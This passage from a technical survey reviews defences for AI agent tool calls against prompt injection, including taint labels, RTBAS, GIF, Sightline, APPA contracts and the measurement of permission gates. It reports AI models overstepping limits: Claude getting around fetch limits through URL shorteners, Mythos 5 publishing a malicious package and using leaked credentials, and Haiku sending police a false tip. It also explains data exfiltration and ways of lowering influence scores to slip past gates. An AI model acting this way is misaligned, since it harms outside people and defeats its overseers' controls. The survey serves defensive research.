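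Fixing the plan in advance stopped nearly all the attacks even without label checks. In the single-request test, four of 949 succeeded. The label checks stopped those four but cut the number of completed tasks by almost half. In the test with several requests, AgentDojo counted two attacks as successful although SPA had rejected the plan.

These figures probably understate the value of the labels. A planted instruction has little effect on a fixed plan, so labels matter most for poisoned values such as Acme's account number, but the attacks in this test rarely exploited values stored in memory. Even when the planning model could read those values directly, only 0.6% of attacks succeeded.

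A malicious tool can also influence the plan through its description. SPA has a stricter mode that hides the descriptions of installed tools. In this mode, a model first invents the tools that the request seems to need, and a later step matches them to real ones. This matching failed in about three-quarters of trials, and the agent completed only 14.1% of single-request tasks even without label checks.

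### Tasks that need untrusted text for planning

Planning in advance doesn't work when the next step depends on what the untrusted text says. To find the cause of a crash, the triage agent has to work out from the issue which file to open. A planner that can't read the issue could write this:

```
path = quarantined("Which file is this crash in?", issue)
code = read_file(path)
```

The steps are fixed, but a stranger's text now determines which private file the agent reads. Debugging also usually takes several rounds because one file leads to another, and the planner can't know in advance how many rounds it will need or what to do in each. If the plan leaves these decisions to the quarantined model, an attacker can influence them as well.

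The same problem arises when a user asks an agent to follow the instructions in a document. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* observes that users often give agents incomplete instructions and expect them to find the rest while working. Skills and MCP tool descriptions also rely on agents following instructions they find during a task.

In other tasks, the steps are known but a value must come from an untrusted source. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to look up a cake recipe and buy any special ingredients. A planner can write every step in advance, but a strict label check blocks the purchase because the shopping list comes from a stranger's website. About half of SPA's single-request trials with label checks ended in a rejected plan, typically for this reason. In the recipe example, a person can resolve the problem by checking the list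 once. A debugging session is harder to approve because the issue may influence every step.

### Why taint tools have no summary for a model call

The alternative is to let the model read the untrusted text and then work out which parts it used. Taint-tracking tools solve a similar problem for ordinary libraries with *data-flow summaries*. A summary describes which of a function's inputs can reach its output, so the tool doesn't have to analyse the function's code.

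*Crossing the NL/PL Divide* (Xu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) explains why no fixed summary works for a model call. If a program inserts a customer's review into a prompt, the output may contain a translation of the review, a rating from 1 to 5, or nothing from it, depending on the rest of the prompt and on the model. The paper reports that standard tools such as CodeQL and Semgrep don't treat a model's output as a possible source of tainted data.

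To find out what happens in practice, researchers collected 4,154 Python files that call language models. They used GPT-5.2 to fill in plausible values for the prompts and generate the outputs, then used 24 labels to classify how each of 9,083 inserted values had affected the output. Key terms from the value reappeared in the output in 41.2% of cases. In about 15%, the model ignored the value, refused the request or lacked what it needed to use the value. The conservative rule was therefore right about 85% of the time. It is probably right less often in an agent's session, because the context accumulates everything the agent has read, while a programmer chooses the values in a prompt for a purpose.

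Another test measured whether the labels help trace data from a prompt to a dangerous operation, such as running generated code. It covered 353 pairs of a value and an operation. In 110 of them, an attacker who controlled the value could influence the operation.

| Method | False alarms (of 243) | Missed flows (of 110) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| treat every model output as tainted | 243 | 0 |
| use the labels alone | 204 | 2 |
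| have Claude Opus 4.6 judge the code, prompt and output | 28 | 22 |
| filter by label, then have Claude Opus 4.6 check the code | 2 | 14 |

The labels alone removed only 39 false alarms, because most of the rest came from what the program did with the output afterwards. The combined method is useful for finding bugs, but it missed 14 of 110 real flows, which is too many for a gate that skips approval whenever it finds no flow. Each label also describes only one output for one value, and a model may ignore a harmless value but still follow an attacker's instructions in the same place.

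### Passing on only the labels that mattered

*Permissive propagation* gives the output only the labels of the inputs that influenced it. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues) tests two ways of finding those inputs, one based on retrieving relevant text and the other on a language model that looks up similar examples. In more than 85% of cases in an agent setting, the paper's method did better than asking a model to predict the output's label. That figure doesn't measure how often the method dropped a label it should have kept.

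A wrongly dropped label does little harm if the model then regenerates its answer without the text the label belonged to. Siddiqui and colleagues do this, but finding the right subset of inputs takes many extra model calls. Zhong and colleagues estimate 16 to 64 with a typical set of labels.

RTBAS needs only one extra model call for each step:

1. A *screener* estimates which passages in the context matter for the next step.
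2. RTBAS combines the labels of those passages.
3. It hides every passage whose label is more restrictive than the result.
4. The model chooses its next tool call from what remains.
5. If that call breaks a rule, RTBAS asks the user.

In the five-step session, the screener should find that deleting the build depends only on the engineer's request. RTBAS then hides the web page and the notes, and it allows the deletion because the remaining context is trusted.

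RTBAS has two kinds of screener. One is a language model that reads the context and identifies the relevant passages. The other uses a small open model to measure *attention*, the weight a model gives to each part of its input as it writes. A small neural network then uses these measurements to estimate whether each passage is relevant, and it was right in 81% of test cases.

Zhong and colleagues argue that the screener's mistakes can't compromise security, which is almost right. If the screener wrongly leaves out the web page, RTBAS hides the page and the model has to work without it. But the screener itself has read the page, so hostile text could still affect which other passages it hides, which leaves a narrow implicit flow.

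To measure the mistakes, RTBAS's developers wrote 37 test cases involving private data in shopping, payments and flight booking. RTBAS was supposed to ask for confirmation only when a call would pass on private data.

| Method | Unnecessary confirmations | Missing confirmations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ask before every call | 11 | 0 |
| hide all private data and never ask | 0 | 19 |
| RTBAS with a language model as screener | 3 | 4 |
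| RTBAS with attention | 6 | 4 |

A missing confirmation usually meant that RTBAS had hidden data the task needed, such as a card number for a booking. The errors therefore made the agent less useful but did not publish anyone's data.

On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o, RTBAS stopped every attack that broke the policy. One attack that didn't break the policy succeeded because the text containing it was labeled as written by the user and therefore trusted. Without attacks, the number of completed tasks fell by 10% with the language model as screener and by 7.4% with attention. The losses were largest in the Slack tasks, where the agent completed only 22% and 33%, respectively. Many of these tasks require the agent to read a website and act on its content, which Zhong and colleagues consider inherently unsafe without a person's approval. In the banking tasks, RTBAS took about twice as long as an unprotected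 agent.

### Measuring how much influence a passage had

Influence can also be measured by degree. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) defines *geometric information flow*, which measures how much a model's output would change if a passage changed slightly. A model converts each token into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. If small random noise *U*, with variance τ, is added to the embeddings of one passage, and *Y* is the next token, the flow is the mutual information *I*(*U*; *Y*), which is how much seeing *Y* would reveal about *U*.

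Calculating this exactly is impractical for a large model, so GIF uses the bound

*I*(*U*; *Y*) ≤ ½ Σ log(1 + τλᵢ) + a small error

Each λᵢ measures how strongly the probabilities of the next token respond when the embeddings move in one direction. If no direction has any effect, every λᵢ is zero, and so is their sum. A computer-checked proof shows that the error shrinks faster than τ as the noise gets smaller. In practice, GIF estimates a simpler quantity, the sum of the λᵢ, from a few random directions.

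In the paper's example, an agent screens job applications, and one applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction to recommend them at a salary of $200,000. According to GIF, 82 bits of information flowed into the recommendation from the hidden instruction, 27 from the employer's hiring criteria and 16 from the remaining text. A gate could treat that pattern as a sign that the applicant had taken control of the decision.

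GIF found nearly all the harmful flows in three benchmarks of prompt injection and privacy leaks. A small model whose attention was directed to suspicious passages by GIF matched or beat GPT-5.5 as a judge at up to 81 times lower cost. Scores from a small open model also carried over to models up to 200 times larger, so a company could use GIF even if it can't inspect the internals of its main model.

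### When the attacker writes the input

GIF's proof covers small changes to the text, but an attacker can replace the text entirely. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sightline*, show how far apart the two can be. Suppose a model has to answer "allow" or "block", and a number *u* taken from a stranger's text determines which. The probability of "allow" is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−20*u*))

If *u* is 1, the model almost certainly answers "allow". A slight change in *u* barely affects that probability, so the gradient of log *p* is only about 0.00000004. If *u* is −1, the model answers "block". Measuring influence by the gradient therefore gives almost zero even though the stranger's text decides the answer.

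This helps an attacker because an instruction that makes the model more certain can also lower its own influence score. Such certainty is common. In one in five of the Qwen3-8B outputs that Xu and colleagues examined, less than 1% of the probability was left for other tokens. GIF still did well on its benchmarks, but benchmark attacks are usually written to make a model follow them, not to lower an influence score.

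Removing a passage to see whether the output changes can fail in a different way, by missing the influence of duplicated text. If an attacker puts the same instruction in an issue and in a comment below it, removing only one copy doesn't change the output, so neither appears to matter. When Xu and colleagues tested this method on duplicated content, it was only slightly to moderately better than guessing.

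The paper's own tool, Sightline, measures attention instead. The paper proves that a small change in a passage can affect the output only through later positions' attention to that passage. But models also attend to text they don't use, so Sightline is trained on labelled examples to recognise which attention patterns indicate real use. It scores each passage and drops the passage's information-flow label if the score falls below a threshold.

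Sightline sets the threshold using examples in which the passage did influence the output. With 999 independent examples and a target of at most 1% missed flows, it would use the tenth-lowest score. If a new example comes from the same distribution, the chance that it scores lower is at most 10 in 1,000. In tests on four models, Sightline missed about 1% of real flows and removed 43.9–65.6% of the false ones.

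Real flows are much more common than false ones, however. In Sightline's data, 12–14% of inserted values did not reach the output, so out of 1,000 values, Sightline would remove roughly 57 to 85 unnecessary labels and about nine necessary ones. Sightline let no attack call through in its test with an agent. But an attacker can choose text unlike that data and keep rewriting it until the score falls below the threshold, so Sightline's 1% limit does not apply to an attacker who adapts to it.

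The remedies therefore leave different guarantees when an attacker writes some of the input:

| Method | What it relies on | What an attacker can still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| combined label of the whole context | correct labels on the data | cause many legitimate calls to be blocked |
| CaMeL | a plan made without untrusted text, and a correct policy for each tool | choose values that the policies allow |
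| SPA | a plan made without untrusted text, and correct labels and policies | choose values that the policies allow, or cause plans to be rejected |
| RTBAS | correct labels, and a model that can work with passages missing | affect which passages the screener hides |
| GIF or Sightline used to drop labels | an accurate estimate of influence | get a harmful call past the gate by lowering the score |

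With RTBAS, a wrong estimate mainly makes the agent less useful. When GIF or Sightline is used to drop labels, a wrong estimate can let an attack through, because the hostile text has already influenced the call. A company can avoid this by using the estimate only to decide which passages to hide, then having the model generate the call again. This takes more time and money, but the hidden text can't directly influence the new call.

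Hiding text doesn't help when the call really depends on it. If the triage agent explains a crash using a stranger's issue and private source code, its comment should carry the labels of both, even with a perfect estimate of influence.

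## Calls to outside services whose code cannot be seen

Suppose the company gives its triage agent a fifth tool, `search_bugs(query)`, which looks up known bugs in open-source libraries. Another company runs the tool as a remote MCP server and describes it as read-only. The triage company can't analyse the tool's source code or watch its process in a sandbox, so `search_bugs` is an *opaque service*, one whose code and internal state the caller can't inspect.

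### What the caller can't infer

When a server returns bugs in reply to a `search_bugs` call, the caller can't tell from the reply whether the server also changed something, such as a customer record or an invoice. Calls to the same address can have different effects, because the server may use a word in the arguments to decide which function to run.

The server may also make onward calls to other companies, and the caller sees at most indirect signs of them. Padilla tested 414 live MCP servers in July 2026, partly to see whether outsiders could make them send requests to internal addresses of their cloud provider. In one confirmed case, the evidence was that the reply took 11.9 seconds instead of the usual 0.3, a delay that a quick onward call would not cause.

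A server can keep any data it receives, and a caller's agreement with one provider doesn't bind the other services that provider contacts. For example, according to *Web fetch tool*, Anthropic's documentation for a tool that retrieves web pages, the basic version qualifies for an arrangement under which Anthropic retains no data, but the websites it contacts may keep any parameters in the URL.

The server's owner can also replace its code at any time. A company can store an effect set with the exact version of a local tool, but it can't verify which version a remote server is running. Of the servers that Padilla had confirmed in one scan, 41.6% had disappeared about 72 hours later. Disappearing is different from changing behaviour, but it suggests that a review can go out of date within days. On each connection, the gate can compare the tool's description and schema with the reviewed copies.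 This detects changes to the description or schema, but it misses code changes that leave both the same.

### Reads that send data

HTTP, the protocol of the web, classes some request methods as *safe*, including GET, which fetches a page. The standard, quoted in thoughtbot's *HTTP Safety Doesn't Happen by Accident*, defines a safe method as one where the client "does not request, and does not expect, any state change" on the server. The same passage still allows the server to do something harmful. An older edition, reproduced in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Safe Methods*, states that nobody can ensure that a GET request has no side effects, and that some services treat side effects as a feature. "Safe" therefore describes what the caller asks for, and the caller has to trust the server to comply.

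The definition also ignores the data that the request carries. Willison (2025) describes a common attack in which an attacker uses hostile text to get a model to gather private data, encode it in an address on the attacker's site and fetch that address. The attacker then reads the data from the site's log. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2025) defines a newer method, QUERY, as safe, although a QUERY request can carry a body of content. A gate that took "safe" to mean "sends nothing" would let an agent put a private file in a QUERY request.

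The effect set of `search_bugs` must therefore include `send-out`, even if the tool is read-only. Once the agent has read `notes.md`, any query counts as critical under the company's table, because the query may contain part of the notes.

Restricting which addresses a tool can fetch helps prevent leaks. Anthropic's fetch tool accepts only addresses that the user supplied or that earlier searches and fetches returned, so a model can't compose one that contains a secret. But in July 2026, Willison (2026) reported that Ayush Paul had found a flaw in this design. The model's choice among permitted addresses can still carry information. If a page has 26 links, one for each letter, a model can spell out a password by following the links for its letters in order.

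Agents sometimes bypass such limits without an attacker. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists cases in which Claude used URL shortening services to get around limits in its fetch tool. A shortened URL redirects the request to another address, so a rule that checks only the shortened URL doesn't limit where the request ends up.

### Limits and promises

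Without seeing the code, a caller can still use four things to judge what a call may do. They differ in who enforces them:

| Bound | Who enforces it | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| permitted hosts | the caller's own network or sandbox | what a permitted host does with the data, including onward calls |
| scope of the credential | the service that checks the credential | misuse within the scope |
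| published contract, such as documentation, MCP hints or retention terms | nobody while the call runs | any behaviour that breaks the contract |
| test environment | whoever configured its isolation | different behaviour in production |

A *credential*, such as an access token, has a *scope* that lists what its holder may do. Suppose `search_bugs` needs to look at the company's GitHub issues, and the company gives it a token that can only read public ones. GitHub will refuse any attempt to delete an issue with that token, whatever code the bug-search company runs. The gate can therefore use the scope as an upper bound:

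effects on the GitHub account through this token ⊆ effects that the token permits

This works because GitHub, not the bug-search company, checks the token. If the token is for the bug-search service, its scope limits what the agent can request, but the scope is only the company's promise about what the service does. Some services don't check credentials at all, and 91.8% of the servers in Padilla's tests lacked OAuth, the usual standard for granting limited access.

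A test environment can reveal effects but can't rule them out, so `search_bugs` starts with all five, and the gate should remove an effect only if an enforced limit rules it out. The tool runs on another company's machine and has no access to the agent's disk, which rules out `write-local` and `delete-local`. If its only token can't read private data, the tool has none to return, which rules out `read-private`. No limit rules out `read-untrusted` or `send-out`, so the gate should keep both.

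### What an APPA contract contains

*APPA*, a design from Archestra, a company that sells agent infrastructure, turns what an operator knows about a tool into a contract that a gate can check. The contract has three parts:

- the label that the tool's result will add to the session
- *effect tokens*, which the gate writes to a permanent log when the tool reports success
- requirements for the call, such as a minimum level of trust, a permitted audience, an authority's approval, or a token that must or must not already be in the log

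An effect set lists what a call may do, while an effect token records what a call reportedly did. Operators can use tokens to write rules about the order of calls. For example, a payment tool could require the token `approved` and the absence of the token `paid`, so that the agent pays each invoice only after approval and only once.

A call that fails or has an unknown outcome adds no token. If a bank completes a transfer but its reply gets lost, the log doesn't contain `paid`, and the agent can pay again. *APPA* acknowledges this gap. The tool can close it only by checking whether the first call succeeded or by sending an *idempotency key*, an identifier that lets the bank recognise a repeated request.

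### A tool that reads a ledger and emails it

Let *L* be the session's current label and *d* the label that the contract expects the result to add. In the notation used earlier for joining labels, APPA computes the label that the session would have after the call,

*L*′ = *L* ⊔ *d*

and checks the call's requirements against *L*′ instead of *L*. The difference matters for `share_legal_packet`, a tool in APPA's tests that reads a confidential finance ledger and emails it to someone in a single call. Suppose the agent has read only public data so far and the recipient is an outside lawyer.

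| Label checked | Permitted readers | May the lawyer receive it? | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *L*, before the call | everyone | yes | the tool emails the ledger, and the session's label changes afterwards |
| *L*′, as it would be after the call | the finance team | no | the gate blocks the call before the tool reads or sends anything |

Checking the labels of the arguments wouldn't help either, because the agent supplies only the recipient and never handles the ledger.

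If the recipient belongs to the finance team, the requirement is met. The agent must still explicitly accept that the session's audience will shrink to that team, because the smaller audience may block later calls.

APPA also checks the result before the model sees it. If the result's label is more restrictive than the contract predicted, the gate can keep the result out of the session. This protects the model's context and later calls, but it can't undo what the service has already done. If the contract failed to mention the ledger, for example, the email has already been sent by the time APPA checks the result.

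*APPA* assumes that contracts are accurate. An operator who can't see the code could set *d* to the most restricted data that the service's credentials can reach. A service whose token can read the ledger would then count as returning the ledger on every call. This is often too strict, but the operator can fix it by issuing a narrower token.

### Results with unknown labels

Most outside tools come without labels, and treating all their results as untrusted and secret would soon cause label creep. APPA instead marks the label as *unknown* and postpones the question until the answer matters. The session's state becomes a pair (*L*, *U*), where *L* combines the labels established so far and *U* is the set of results whose labels are still unknown. Combining two pieces of data gives

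(*L*₁ ⊔ *L*₂, *U*₁ ∪ *U*₂)

Suppose nobody has labelled the results of `search_bugs`:

1. The agent searches, and the gate adds the result to *U*.
2. The agent reads issue 42 and compares it with the result. Neither step requires a particular label, so the gate blocks nothing.
3. The agent tries to post a comment. `post_comment` requires data that everyone may read, so the gate now needs the result's label.
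4. The gate runs a *cast*, a function that the operator has registered for this purpose. The cast finds that the result came from a public bug database and labels it as untrusted and readable by everyone.
5. The gate adds that label to *L* and checks the call. If no suitable cast exists or the cast fails, the gate refuses the call.

Each cast has a ceiling, the most permissive label it may assign. If the ceiling for search results is "untrusted, readable by everyone", the cast can never mark a result as trusted, even if it uses a language model and hostile text deceives that model. The cast can still make harmful mistakes within its ceiling, such as marking a private result as public. APPA's proof that missing labels never let an extra call through assumes that casts don't make such mistakes.

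The proof also covers only the labels on results. A tool without a contract has no requirements for the gate to check, so nothing would stop the agent from putting private notes in a query to `search_bugs`. An operator adopting APPA gradually should therefore write the audience requirements for every outside tool before writing the labels on results.

### Reading untrusted text in a child branch

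Once a call fails a trust or audience requirement, reading more data can't help, because each result leaves the session's label unchanged or makes it more restrictive. APPA's gate therefore returns a list of possible remedies when it refuses a call. For example, the operator may have registered a function that removes the sensitive part of the data, or a person may be able to approve the call. Such an approval covers only that exact call and doesn't relax the session's label.

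The agent can also avoid the problem by doing a risky read in a *child branch*, a temporary copy of the conversation. The triage agent could use one to sort an issue:

1. The main agent fixes the form of the answer, such as "crash" or "question" plus one of eight component names.
2. The child starts with the main agent's conversation and label. If it started with a clean label, the agent could use it to launder private data that it had already read.
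3. The child reads the issue. Its label becomes untrusted, while the main agent's label stays the same.
4. The gate checks that the answer has the agreed form, passes it on and discards the rest of the child's conversation.

The form may contain yes-or-no values, bounded numbers and choices from fixed lists, but no free text. This design resembles the dual-model pattern, except that an ordinary agent opens a branch only when it needs one. The two label checks can run in a gateway between the agent and its MCP servers, but branches also require control over the model's context.

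A stranger's issue can still make the child choose the wrong component. Checking the answer's form doesn't show that the answer is true, so the operator has to decide whether the main agent may treat it as trusted. Short answers can also leak private data. The answer in this example carries up to four bits, and ten whole numbers below 1,000 carry about 100 bits. *APPA* therefore doesn't let a form check alone widen the audience. Discarding a branch doesn't undo its outside effects, so if the child sent an email, the email stays sent and its token stays in the log.

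### APPA's 6,600 test episodes

APPA's developers ran 3,600 episodes on AgentThreatBench, whose 24 tasks cover poisoned memory, hijacked goals and stolen data, and 3,000 on Bench-Corp, which has 20 longer office tasks. They ran each task five times with every combination of three models, five set-ups and two kinds of prompt. One kind, the "chaos" prompt, encouraged the model to follow instructions embedded in data.

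Only 1,320 of the episodes used the full guard, and no attack succeeded in them. These episodes repeat just 44 task designs, which limits what the result can show. The table gives the results with the chaos prompt. In it, FIDES refers to a policy that APPA's developers wrote with Microsoft's tools. That policy tracked labels but didn't hide data from the model.

| Benchmark | Model | Tasks completed, APPA | Tasks completed, FIDES | Attacks that succeeded, FIDES |
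| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentThreatBench | GPT-5.6 Luna | 70.0% | 60.8% | 25.0% |
| AgentThreatBench | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 69.2% | 74.2% | 30.0% |
| AgentThreatBench | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 76.7% | 64.2% | 30.8% |
| Bench-Corp | GPT-5.6 Luna | 89% | 36% | 34% |
| Bench-Corp | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89% | 38% | 35% |
| Bench-Corp | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 91% | 45% | 26% |

The Bench-Corp comparison is weak evidence against FIDES. Its tasks test rules about exact recipients, the order of approvals and sending something only once, and the FIDES policy contained no such rules.

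The developers also tested APPA with parts removed. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the full guard completed 88% of the Bench-Corp tasks across both prompts. It completed 35% without the suggested remedies and 56.5% without child branches. No attack succeeded with or without these parts, so the security came from the checks, while the remedies let the agent complete more tasks.

With ordinary prompts, APPA completed 71 of 150 memory tasks, while the FIDES policy completed all 150. But the FIDES policy did not guard the path from memory to the user, and 103 of 150 memory attacks succeeded against it with the chaos prompt.

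The main limitation of the tests for opaque services is that the developers could find out what every benchmark tool did before writing its contract. The tests don't measure what happens when a service does more than its contract says.

### When the environment isn't what someone declared

A gate can have an accurate contract for a tool and still misclassify a call because the call reaches a different system than expected. For example, an agent may use the same command to publish a package to a practice registry on an isolated machine or to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The first call is `write-local`, while the second is `send-out` and may lead to strangers' computers running the code.

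In an evaluation that *ETAS* cites, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package while supposedly offline. A misunderstanding with an outside partner had left the connection open, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The model had found a fictional company's setup instructions, which named a package missing from PyPI, and gave its own package that name. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it, including one that belonged to a security company. The model used credentials leaked from that system to enter the company's database, so the scope of the credentials it had been issued didn't limit what it could reach.

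In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been told they were offline. It revised that view in September after further experiments. When researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. One type of monitor, which read the model's reasoning after the run, would have missed the incident because that reasoning led it to conclude that everything was simulated. A gate therefore shouldn't rely on the agent's account of where it is running.

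The gate can instead test the declaration that a session is offline. Before the session, the sandbox can try to contact several outside hosts, and the gate can refuse to start if any responds. Until that test passes, the gate shouldn't remove `send-out` from any tool on the grounds that the network is closed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an additional safeguard, a classifier that looks for models unexpectedly gaining internet access. The classifier blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

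A call can be misclassified even when its declaration is correct. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a test of its hacking skills. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model took actions beyond the test's scope that affected real people and organisations.

The October report covers unintended actions that Anthropic considers much less severe than the earlier incidents. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Its task was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page concerned an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia, and the model sent the police an invented tip. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police marked the tip as spam but didn't know where it came from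 until Anthropic told them more than two months later.

The Claude model's instructions prohibited logins, purchases and destructive submissions, but they "did not rule out form submissions", according to the passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). A newsletter form and a police tip form can send the same kind of HTTP request, so a gate can't distinguish them by HTTP method. It could automatically allow forms on an operator-reviewed list and require a person's approval for all others.

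## Testing whether the classification is right

A gate can put a dangerous call in too low a class, which is a *miss*, or a harmless call in too high a class, which is a *false alarm*. For testing, a call can count as dangerous if the company would want a person to review it before it runs.

### Two error rates

Each error has its own rate:

miss rate = dangerous calls classed too low ÷ all dangerous calls

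false-alarm rate = harmless calls classed too high ÷ all harmless calls

A company needs to measure both misses and false alarms, because a gate can avoid all misses by stopping every call, or all false alarms by allowing every call. Overall accuracy can't replace these two measures. If 50 of 10,000 calls are dangerous, a gate that allows every call is right 99.5% of the time but misses all 50.

The denominators are easy to get wrong. *Bounded Loops* (2026) tests gates that check an agent's finished work, rather than its tool calls, on 233 altered files. Of these, 171 were broken and 62 were still correct, so misses are a share of 171 and false alarms a share of 62. In an earlier round, the gates returned an error instead of a verdict on 84 of the files. The developers left those files out of the count, which made the remaining results look perfect. A test of a tool-call gate should count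 each such error as a stopped call or an allowed call, depending on what the gate does next.

Error rates also depend on which calls are in the test. Claude Code has an "auto mode", in which a language model decides whether commands may run without the user's approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a false-alarm rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls. The miss rate was 5.7% on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out, and 17% on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. With only 52 actions, the true miss rate for such actions could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

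Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous server-administration tasks and found a miss rate of 81.0%. They attribute the gap to the different workload. More than a third of the actions in their test were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without consulting the model. Among the actions the model did check, the miss rate was 70.3%. The overall rate reflects the protection a user gets, because it includes the actions the model never checked.

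### How false alarms fill the queue

Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 calls, of which 50 are dangerous, and its gate sends every stopped call to a person. Auto mode has a quick filter, followed by a slower check of whatever the filter stops. If the company's gate had the error rates that Anthropic measured on real calls, the queue would look like this:

| Gate | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Harmless calls in the queue | Dangerous calls in the queue | Dangerous calls missed |
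| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| quick filter only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 846 | 47 | 3 |
| both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 40 | 42 | 8 |

With the quick filter alone, only about one in 19 calls in the queue is dangerous. Even a false-alarm rate of 1% would add about 100 harmless calls to the queue, twice the total number of dangerous calls. The second stage shortens the queue to 82 calls but lets about five more dangerous ones through.

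A long queue can also cause misses, because reviewers stop paying attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary approval requests. About 17% rejected it when it appeared early in a session, but about 5% did when it appeared after 50 or more requests. At 5%, a reviewer would stop two or three of the 47 dangerous calls in the longer queue. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so engineers protecting their own code may be more careful.

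### Finding out what a call really did

To count errors, the company needs to know the true effects of each test call. It can find many of them by running the call in isolation:

1. Set up a fresh virtual machine with a copy of the repository and some invented private files.
2. Save the effect set that the gate predicts.
3. Run the call. Record the processes it starts, the files they read, change or delete, and every network connection they attempt.
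4. Translate the record into the company's five effects, using its lists of private folders and outside hosts.
5. Compare the result with the prediction.

Attempted connections count as network effects even if the test network blocks them. Having a dummy server accept the connections is better than blocking them, because a program that can't connect may stop before it does anything else.

Suppose the gate predicts only `write-local` for `make docs`, but the test also records an upload of the finished pages:

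| | Effects | Class of the call alone | Class after the agent has read a private file |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted | `write-local` | medium | medium |
| Observed | `write-local`, `send-out` | medium | high |

A test that compared only the classes of single calls would miss this mistake, so the company should compare effect sets. As with recordings of single tools, an unpredicted effect proves an error, but if a predicted effect doesn't appear, someone has to read the code before counting it as a false alarm.

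The test environment can also change what an agent does. In one of the container runs by Taneja and Weber, an agent tried to install a program with Homebrew, a package manager, and failed. It then downloaded and ran code from the network instead, which it might not have done on a laptop where Homebrew worked. In an earlier version of their experiment, agents attempted a forbidden action for 4 of 54 skills, and in the later version for 23 of 53. Taneja and Weber think the main reason is that the later agents could run commands, while the earlier ones spent their turns working out whether their tools worked.

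The company also has to choose which calls to test. Taneja and Weber checked 50 random calls that their gate had held for review and judged that it had classified 49 correctly. This kind of check can't find dangerous calls that the gate allowed. Random checks of allowed calls can find them, but slowly. In the two-stage example above, only about one allowed call in 1,200 is dangerous.

Adding dangerous calls on purpose is faster, but the gate's author shouldn't be the only person to write them, because that author's calls would mostly cover mistakes they had already thought of. For some of the tests in *Bounded Loops*, AI agents wrote broken files from a description of the task, without access to the checker's code. These files exposed four defects in a checker that automatic edits could not test properly.

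Recordings on the test machine don't capture what a remote service such as `search_bugs` stores, changes or passes on. If the company has a test account with the service, it can compare the account before and after the call. The comparison shows changes that the account's owner can see, but not copies the service keeps or calls it makes to other services.

### One benchmark, two averages

Even when the right answers are known, the overall score depends on how the evaluator averages the results. Taneja and Weber built a benchmark of 64 shell commands to test their resolver. Five are unchanged controls, and the other 59 are dangerous commands rewritten using eight techniques that preserve their effects. The resolver passes a case if it gives the rewrite a class at least as severe as the original's.

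The resolver passed 44 of the 59 cases, or 75%, but its average pass rate is only 52% if each technique counts equally. It passed every case for two of the techniques, which make up 35 of the 59 cases because the program that generated the rewrites happened to produce more variants of them. Taneja and Weber therefore use 52% as their headline figure.

Neither average predicts the miss rate in real use, because ordinary agents use some forms of a command far more often than others, and an attacker would choose a form that the classifier misses.

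### What a run without failures proves

Suppose a gate handles *n* test calls without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 95% confidence, the test rules out every failure rate that would make such a clean result less than 5% likely. The highest rate it can't rule out satisfies

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

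For ten clean runs, the bound *p* is 25.9%, which means that a gate with a 25.9% failure rate would still have a 5% chance of passing all ten. It isn't the chance that the next run will fail. For large *n*, *p* is close to 3/*n*.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 44 | 6.6% |
| 72 | 4.1% |
| 720 | 0.42% |
| 1,320 | 0.23% |

Even a gate that failed in 0.23% of cases would have about a 90% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 cases.

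The last row matches the 1,320 attack-free episodes in *APPA*, but these repeat 44 task designs about 30 times each. If a gate stops an attack once because its rule covers that attack, it will probably stop the same attack the next 29 times too. At the extreme, if every repeat gives the same result, there are only 44 independent trials and the bound is 6.6%. The right bound is between 6.6% and the figure in the last row.

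Anthropic reports a similar test of auto mode, in which an outside company, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attacks succeeded against Anthropic's models. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is therefore between 0.42%, if all 720 runs are independent, and 4.1%, if repeated runs of a scenario always have the same outcome.

The bound also assumes that the trials resemble the calls the gate will handle later. This is a problem if a company uses a record of approved calls to decide when an agent no longer needs approval. Taneja and Weber point out that a reviewer may have been catching the bad calls, in which case a clean record is evidence about the reviewer rather than the agent.

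### Attackers aren't a random sample

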